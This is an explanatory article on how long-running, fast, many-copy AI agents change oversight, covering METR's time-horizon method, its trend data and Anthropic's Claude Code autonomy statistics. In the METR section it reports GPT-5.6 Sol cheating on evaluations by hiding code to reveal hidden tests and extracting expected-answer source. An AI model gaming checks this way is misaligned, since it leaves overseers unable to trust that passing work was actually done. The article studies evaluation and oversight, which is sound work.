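# Properties of future general-purpose AI systems that change how they can be overseen and deployed

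## Which systems are compared, and where the list of properties comes from

A general-purpose AI system is one that can do many different tasks, including ones its developers did not build it for. The best-known examples are the large language models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and what they write depends on their weights, the numbers they learned in training. Oversight means all the ways people, with or without automated help, notice what such a system does and can correct or stop it. Deployment means putting the system to use, inside or outside the company that made it, with particular permissions and a particular set of users.

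The simplest picture of oversight is based on the chatbot of early 2023. Newer systems differ from it in ways other than how well they answer questions. They work for hours or days without a person, run fast and in many copies that can share what they learn, and handle more than text.

### The chatbot of early 2023

In early 2023, ChatGPT answered questions with text, and a faulty line of code or bad legal advice in an answer had no effect until the reader used it. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, described ChatGPT that February as reactive, with risks that "exist but are bounded". He expected much higher risks from proactive assistants that answer email and act on their owner's behalf, which he thought people would soon want to build.

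*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK Government discussion paper, describes the technology as of October 2023. Models regularly made errors and could not check their own work. Answering a user's question did not change the model, and most models had no access to up-to-date information. Developers had already tried to build agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or operating software. The paper's example is AutoGPT, which took a goal and tried to complete it step by step. Some people claimed that it had built an app, but outsiders found this hard to verify, and it frequently got stuck in a loop.

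Such a system had several properties by default that made reading its answers a decent way to supervise it. It produced few outputs per person, because it answered only when asked, and it produced them at a pace a reader could follow. The outputs were text, so checking them required only knowledge of the subject. Each conversation involved one system, so a reader who caught a mistake did not have to look for other copies making the same one. The model did not change between releases, so what testers learned about it still held for users until the next release.

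(This is tidier than 2023 really was. OpenAI had begun to attach outside tools to ChatGPT through plugins, and it had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. No doubt plenty of users skimmed. The chatbot is useful as a fixed point to measure from, even if few deployments matched it exactly.)

### A forecast for 2030

In June 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, tried to work out how far from this point the technology would be by the end of the decade. He invented a system, "GPT2030", with the skills, computing resources and speed that one would project for the large language models of 2030, and he gave it five properties:

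1. It outperforms people at particular tasks, among them coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps protein engineering.
2. It works quickly, at a median guess of five times human pace.
3. Whoever trained it can run a great many copies at once, enough for well over a million years of human-pace work.
4. The copies share knowledge, because they have identical weights and an update that one of them earns can go to all.
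5. Its training data go beyond text and images, possibly to things that people have no feel for, such as molecular structures or network traffic.

This list doesn't include long unattended work. Steinhardt treated limits on it as the main constraint on the other properties. He observed that the models of 2023 could produce a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. His "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would manage several human-equivalent days of work before it needed a reset or some steering. At five times human speed, a person would need to step in once every several hours. He added that if such a system could run alone for longer, its impact might be even larger.

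Steinhardt thought that people usually make what he called a zeroth-order forecast, in which they take today's system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecaster measures how fast the system has been improving, extends that rate, and then considers what might slow it down or speed it up. The names come from calculus. If $f(t)$ is some measured quantity and $t_0$ is the present, the zeroth-order forecaster predicts roughly $f(t_0)$ plus a little, and the first-order forecaster starts from $f(t_0) + f'(t_0)\,(t - t_0)$.

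One of Steinhardt's examples is competition mathematics. A Google model named Minerva had reached about 50% on a standard set of problems, and the best score had risen by more than 30 points within a year. Continuing at that rate gives more than 80% for the following year, whereas someone guessing by intuition might have said 60%. The same rate would give more than 100% the year after, which is why the second half of the method, on slowdowns, is needed. Steinhardt distrusted intuition here because forecasters he had earlier commissioned to predict progress in machine learning had guessed too low, with the real results far out in the tail of what they thought possible. He counted himself among the experts who had also underestimated that progress.

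The UK Government's paper warned that quantitative forecasts are often too high or too low. It added that they may leave out factors for which nobody has a trend line, such as what happens when developers combine several AI systems, or how regulation and public acceptance affect uptake. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that besides extrapolating from past capabilities, forecasters should reason from first principles, for instance from the resources the human brain uses, the training data that exist in a field, and the cost of telling a model whether it did a task well.

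This objection may also apply to speed and copy numbers, even though they depend on chips and money rather than skills. After more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chip designs, Steinhardt was still "very uncertain" whether larger models would cancel out the gains from better hardware. His middle 50% range for speed ran from half of human pace to twenty times it, and he thought his ranges were probably too narrow. The list of properties therefore deserves more confidence than the numbers on it, because these systems could still differ from the chatbot in the ways listed even if every figure were wrong.

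### Older lists, and a newer one

Nearly everything on the list had been described before 2023. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala surveyed the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one, including faster thinking, easy copying, the transfer of skills between minds, and new senses, such as one for perceiving program code as directly as people perceive colour. He also considered what each advantage depends on. Some require better hardware, while others, such as skill transfer, require minds that are easy to understand and modify, so that someone can extract a skill from one and install it in another.

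That second condition turned out to be weaker than it looked. Copies of a language model with identical weights can all receive the same update, so they can share a skill without anyone understanding where in the model it is stored.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew a coarser division, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. In the guide's example of how speed differs from numbers, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one. The difference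 matters for oversight because a supervisor has too little time to react to a single very fast system but too few observers to watch a large group of slow ones.

Sotala and Bostrom argued from what computers make possible in principle. Steinhardt added a specific kind of system, a date, and estimates that later measurements can contradict.

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from late January 2026, lists nearly the same properties. Fortune (2026) reported that it predicts "powerful AI" within perhaps one or two years. The system Amodei describes has every interface available to a human who works at a computer, runs as millions of instances, and operates at 10 to 100 times human speed. It also takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works on them alone, asking for clarification when necessary. Long unattended work, earlier described as a bottleneck, is part of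 the definition here. Amodei runs Anthropic, and the UK Government's paper had cautioned that AI companies gain investment when others think their models are powerful. But his list can be useful even to a reader who doubts his dates, because it defines the system separately from when it might arrive.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

Most of these properties are not facts about "the model", and separating the ones that are from the rest is probably the most useful distinction for oversight.

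Training determines only a model's skills and its modalities, which are the kinds of data it takes in or produces. Other properties depend on the hardware and software that run the model, including its speed and the number of copies, where a copy is one running process of the model. Granted autonomy is how much the model may do without approval, as distinct from what it is able to do, and it depends on the permissions that people give the model. Anyone who controls the machines or the settings can change the properties that training doesn't determine in an afternoon, without changing the model's weights.

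The same model can be overseen very differently depending on how it is deployed. A programmer might run Claude Opus 4.6 on a personal laptop through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the default settings. As Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains, those defaults require a person to approve each action. A company might run the same model inside its own network with Fast Mode, which by Anthropic's figure generates output 2.5 times as fast. It might also turn on full auto-approval, so that no person confirms anything in advance, and let the agent hand parts of the job to other copies working in parallel. The programmer sees every action before it happens, but perhaps nobody at the company sees any of them until the job is over. A test of the model alone before release would have returned the same result for both settings, because the weights are identical.

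Anthropic also concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model" but emerges from the model, how the user supervises it, and the design of the product. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems it can reach). Anthropic notes that the same agent has different data access and different stakes on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. This view is correct, as anyone can confirm by changing the settings, but it is also convenient for a developer because it spreads responsibility over customers and users.

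The division is not exact, because what a system can do depends partly on its tools. In Anthropic's example, Claude without tools can read a receipt but cannot file the expense claim. The division also depends on training ending. If a developer keeps updating the weights from what the copies encounter in use, then the weights, the one part that was supposed to stay fixed, change too.

| Property | What the 2023 chatbot let supervisors assume | What mainly sets it |
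|---|---|---|
| Long unattended work | A person reads each answer before anything follows from it | The model's skill, and permissions |
| Operating speed | Output comes at a pace people can follow | Hardware and the software that runs the model |
| Many copies | There is one system to watch | Hardware |
| Shared learning | The version that testers examined is the version in use | The developer's choice to go on training |
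| Interfaces beyond text | Anyone can read the output | Training for the modalities, permissions for the tools |

### A worker with an unfamiliar profile

Steinhardt suggested picturing a system described as working at, say, "five times human speed" as a "sped-up worker" whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses may be nothing like a human's, rather than as a faster human. Humans evolved to deal with the physical world, while models are trained on enormous amounts of internet data, so there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for both. For example, he expected GPT2030 to prove well-posed theorems better than most professional mathematicians, but gave only a 40% chance that any general-purpose model of 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself.

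The unevenness was already visible in 2023. OpenAI's GPT models, the UK Government's paper noted, picked up language before they picked up basic arithmetic.

Supervisors judge colleagues by inference. If someone drafts a flawless contract, they assume that person can also add up the invoice, so they don't check it. This inference is unsafe with these systems, and it is hard to stop making it. Sotala, citing psychological research on how people imagine God, pointed out that people keep attributing human limits and abilities to non-human minds even when explicitly told not to. Figures that convert AI output into years of human work need the same caution, because they cover only the tasks the system can do. A system that does a million years of work on those tasks may still do no competent work on a closely related one.

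### How much of this is still in the future

As of late 2026, existing systems are closer to these "future" systems than the word suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Fast modes and parallel copies are ordinary product features. On GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects showing activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

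These are a company's accounts of its own products. They come mostly from software and formal mathematics, where a machine can check much of the work, and include little about law or medicine. People also still work in the older way. By Anthropic's count, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, which is not far from asking a chatbot a question and reading the reply. The difference between the 2023 chatbot and the systems on these lists is therefore one of degree, and the same model can be used for both short exchanges and long stretches of uninterrupted work on the same day.

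## How researchers measure the length of task an AI can complete alone

The kind of first-order forecast Steinhardt recommended needs a quantity that researchers have measured more than once. For work an AI does alone, they usually use the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a public chart of it.

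The hours in a time horizon refer to how long a person would take to do the task. A model with a 12-hour horizon may never have worked for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would reach by trial and error. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the system can complete. Run length, the clock time for which a system works before it stops or a person steps in, is a separate quantity.

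Completing many short tasks in a row does not lengthen an AI's measured time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, and understanding that fault requires knowing what has already failed.

### Timing people, then running the model

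Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

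METR then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded (the nth root of the product of n times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average). For tasks with no successful attempt, a researcher estimated the length. On the tasks longer than a minute, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

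Next, the model attempts every task, about eight times each in the original study. It works inside a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to tools and returns the results. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

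Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

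$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) records. METR's 80% figure for it was 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. Putting them into the last formula gives

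$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.585$$

and the implied success rate on a one-hour task is

$$p = \sigma\big(0.585 \times \ln(289/60)\big) = \sigma(0.92) \approx 0.71.$$

The slope also has a plain reading. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by $2^{0.585}$, which is almost exactly 1.5.

Someone who gives this model one-hour jobs from the suite and never checks the results should therefore expect about three in ten to fail. The failures won't be spread evenly across jobs, though. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and was inconsistent on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a job belonged to would help a supervisor predict the result far better than the horizon alone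 would.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule in 2025. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a failure at any step ruins the whole, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of task time. Success then decays like a radioactive sample:

$$p = 2^{-t/T}$$

where the half-life $T$ is the 50% horizon. The idea fits what METR had seen when it introduced the measure: agents "struggle with stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than they lack the skill for single steps, in the words of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

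Ord's rule has one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon settles everything else. The 80% horizon must be $T\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32\,T$. For Opus 4.5 that comes to 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. The two curves, both calculated from the model's published horizons, look like this:

| Human time for the task | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
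|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

The fitted curve has more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than Ord's rule. Earlier models deviated from the rule in the same direction, but by less. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them 3.1 times shorter.

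A mixture of tasks can produce the same flat curve even if the failure rate on each task is constant, so the curve doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable the longer it works. Suppose a model had a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success would be 73% on one-hour tasks and 38% on eight-hour tasks, while a single half-life that fitted the first figure would put the second at 8%. GPT-5's pattern of thirds suggests that real task suites are mixed in roughly this way. Recovery from errors may also contribute, since it breaks the assumption that one bad step is fatal. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 version to repeating a failed action, compared with only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model.

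The 27-minute figure is also less reliable than it looks. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting a logistic curve to those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR measured this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by altering the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio between them fell from about ten to about four, which is fairly close to Ord's 3.1.

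So the published figures for Opus 4.5 are inconsistent with a single constant failure rate across the suite, but a roughly constant rate could still hold within one kind of task. For unattended work, this matters most in the bottom row of the table, where METR also has the fewest tasks to check against.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release.

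| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, which is a doubling every four and a half months. METR has published several other rates, and they differ according to the year in which the fit begins and the suite behind it:

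| Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to 2025 | Enlarged, with original results for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

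Much of the difference between the suites comes from a few models. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure needs the most caution because it uses the shortest stretch of data and METR printed no error range for it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts growth at about tenfold a year based on the same release, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing.

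In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regression, a penalty term that pulled $\beta$ toward zero and so flattened every curve. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a flatter curve through its results crosses 50% at a longer task length, which made its horizon too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Because the error had made the trend across models too steep, the doubling times from January are probably a little too short.

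A deeper problem with reading the chart as steady progress is that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that for AIs, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may have come from models crossing this easier range. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5, 27 minutes, is also in this range. Because success rates there barely change with task length, a small change in the results can move the estimated horizon a long way.

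The estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, calculates how uncertainty in these estimates affects the results. Counting the people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The pseudonymous author, who had AI write nearly all the code, notes that the public data can't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend itself.

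This evidence suggests that time horizons on METR's tasks have doubled roughly every four to five months since 2023, but the estimate for any particular model is much less reliable.

### Why the scale ran out

The enlarged suite was already close to its limit when it appeared. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

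Part of the reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. If a model passes most of them, the data don't constrain the curve at longer task lengths. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Its analysis found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest ones are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Adjusting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the adjustment is.

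A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR dropped the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.5 had mostly failed and Opus 4.6 mostly solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, so the drop is probably due to how much weight a few tasks carry. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that by February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* still advises against taking the 12 hours literally, because there are so few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses.

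When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR got three different values for the model's horizon, depending on how it scored the cheating, and considered none of them robust. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts affects how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. Cheating is a more serious problem for a supervisor than an imprecise horizon, because when a model cheats like this, passing an automatic check is no evidence that it did the work.

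METR has since moved toward fewer and harder tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Their updated chart adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The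 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Objections, and how METR answers them

Critics have objected as much to how people use the chart as to the chart itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, explaining that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate every job, because the test tasks come from a few fields and are cleaner than most paid work.

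METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some evidence beyond software by applying a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Some of the data were less reliable than METR's own. The results support the exponential trend, but a 12-hour horizon in software implies almost nothing about the horizon in, say, legal work.

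Automatic scoring is a more serious worry because reinforcement learning is also easiest to use where a machine can check the answer. A suite made of such tasks may therefore measure exactly the skills the models were trained on. METR concedes that performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. It tries to measure this gap with the judgment tasks in its November update, and the results so far suggest that the gap is wide.

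The test conditions are also tidy. METR gives people and models the same self-contained instructions, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing system. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. In another check, on real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire. Someone who knows the code might need only 10 or 20 minutes, so a manager who measures tasks by an experienced colleague's time would need to use a shorter horizon.

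OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026, agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures from actual work that the benchmark curves badly overstate what AI can do.

A 50% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks. METR answers that the choice of threshold hardly affects the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. Although the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over six years,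 they don't necessarily grow equally from one model to the next. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 on the original suite as 2 h 17 min at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The penalty that METR later removed had been lowering the 80% figures, so the true gain may have been larger. Still, the 80% horizon is the better first guide to how long a model can be left alone.

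### Steinhardt's several days

Steinhardt guessed several human-equivalent days for 2030, which is 24 to 40 hours if "several" means three to five eight-hour working days. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, the horizon would have reached 40 hours by July 2026 at the fastest of METR's doubling times, and would reach it by early 2027 at the slowest. By this measure, his date was about three years too late.

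But a system that fails half of its three-day tasks needs steering well before the third day, so the 80% horizon is closer to what Steinhardt had in mind. For Opus 4.6 it was only about 70 minutes. If it doubles every 204 days, as it did up to early 2025, it would reach 24 to 40 hours in the second half of 2028. That would still be before his date, provided that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to the work people give these systems.

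## What changes when a system works for hours or days without a person

A system with an 80% time horizon of several days could do tasks that take a person several days, and succeed about 80% of the time. People often confuse time horizon with run length and granted autonomy. Run length is how long the system itself works, which might be only a few hours for the same task. Granted autonomy is whether people let it attempt the task on its own.

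METR (2026) listed confusion with run length first in a January note on the limits of its measure. Companies also mix up the two. Under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presents estimates of how long users' requests would take a person, followed by the number of hours agents ran.

### A day's work in ten minutes, and a script that runs for a year

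Suppose a fast model is given a programming job that would take a skilled person eight hours and completes it correctly in ten minutes. The task is long in METR's sense, although a single success doesn't show that the model has an eight-hour horizon. The run is short, and the model could have had any degree of autonomy during it. Its user may have let it do whatever it liked or confined it to one folder. A rule requiring a person to check on any agent after an hour would never apply to this run, but the reviewer would still have a day's worth of work to read.

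A twenty-line script might copy a company's files to a second disk every night for a year, with access to every file and nobody approving its actions. Under METR's rule for repeated work, the length of its task is the time a person would need for one night's copying, perhaps five minutes, even though the script repeats it 365 times. The script is easy to supervise because it makes no choices. Someone can read the twenty lines once and know what it will do on the 300th night, unless the disks change.

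| Case | Length of the task for a person | Run length | Granted autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model on a programming job | 8 hours | 10 minutes | Could be anything |
| Nightly backup script | About 5 minutes, repeated | 1 year | Broad access, no approvals |
| Coding agent that asks before every command | 1 hour | A few seconds at a time | Very little |

How hard a long run is to oversee depends less on clock time than on how many choices the system makes between human checks and how much those choices can affect. Run length is a stand-in for these, and a poor one when systems differ in speed. But companies can log run length easily, which is why much of the evidence uses it.

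Granted autonomy is harder to express as one number because an operator can adjust it for each task and tool. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (April 2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, reviews the results afterwards, or lets the agent run until a risk signal, such as an irreversible step, makes it stop and ask. The developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, wanted strict control over some files and much lighter control over others. *Hedwig* also distinguishes checks that the software enforces from those the model is only instructed to follow, which it can ignore.

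### How long people let Claude Code run

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured run length and permissions using two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, so it timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The second was the public interface through which other companies build products on Claude. There Anthropic could examine only single tool calls, such as one command or one message sent, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it.

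The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

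Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Real-time monitoring is one of four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews with developers (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). The others are setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, and reviewing its work afterwards.

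The interruptions are weaker evidence that people are watching than they seem, because someone who comes back from lunch, finds the agent stuck and stops it also counts as having interrupted it. In Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, is to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happen because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone.

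The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, and may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. The analysis covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

On the public interface, Claude found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls. It classed 0.8% as irreversible, for example emails to customers. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because in manual checks Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. The researchers also could not tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Claude found signs of human involvement in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps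 grows.

The 0.8% figure is reassuring about a single action and less so about a long run. It amounts to one action in 125. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 tool calls would contain at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

These actions surely aren't spread evenly across kinds of work. An agent that edits code may take almost none, while one that answers customers may take dozens. A supervisor who leaves an agent alone for a hundred steps needs the rate per run for that kind of work, which can't be calculated from an average over single calls.

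### Does the evidence show a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If this is right, run lengths could rise quickly without any new model, just because people change their settings. A company that reassesses risk only when it releases a model could miss the increase.

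Part of the case that use lags capability rests on comparing two figures. METR originally estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on how long tasks take people and the second is elapsed time, but it still says that together they suggest a lag. This difference could account for the whole gap at the top of the range, since a model that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a 289-minute task in about 41 minutes. METR says only that agents are typically "several times faster", so a factor of seven is possible but not established.

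The comparison also uses a 50% success rate. At 80%, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, or about four minutes of running time at the same assumed speed. The longest turns in Claude Code were already much longer than that. The 45-second median is also weak evidence, since people may have asked for small things.

Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. This suggests that something other than capability contributed, such as growing trust or more ambitious requests. But product changes can also lengthen turns, and Anthropic calls their duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy".

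Anthropic's internal data are better evidence on whether models can handle more autonomy than they are given. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, so employees may have intervened less because the models had improved, in which case autonomy was keeping up with capability and there was little or no gap between them.

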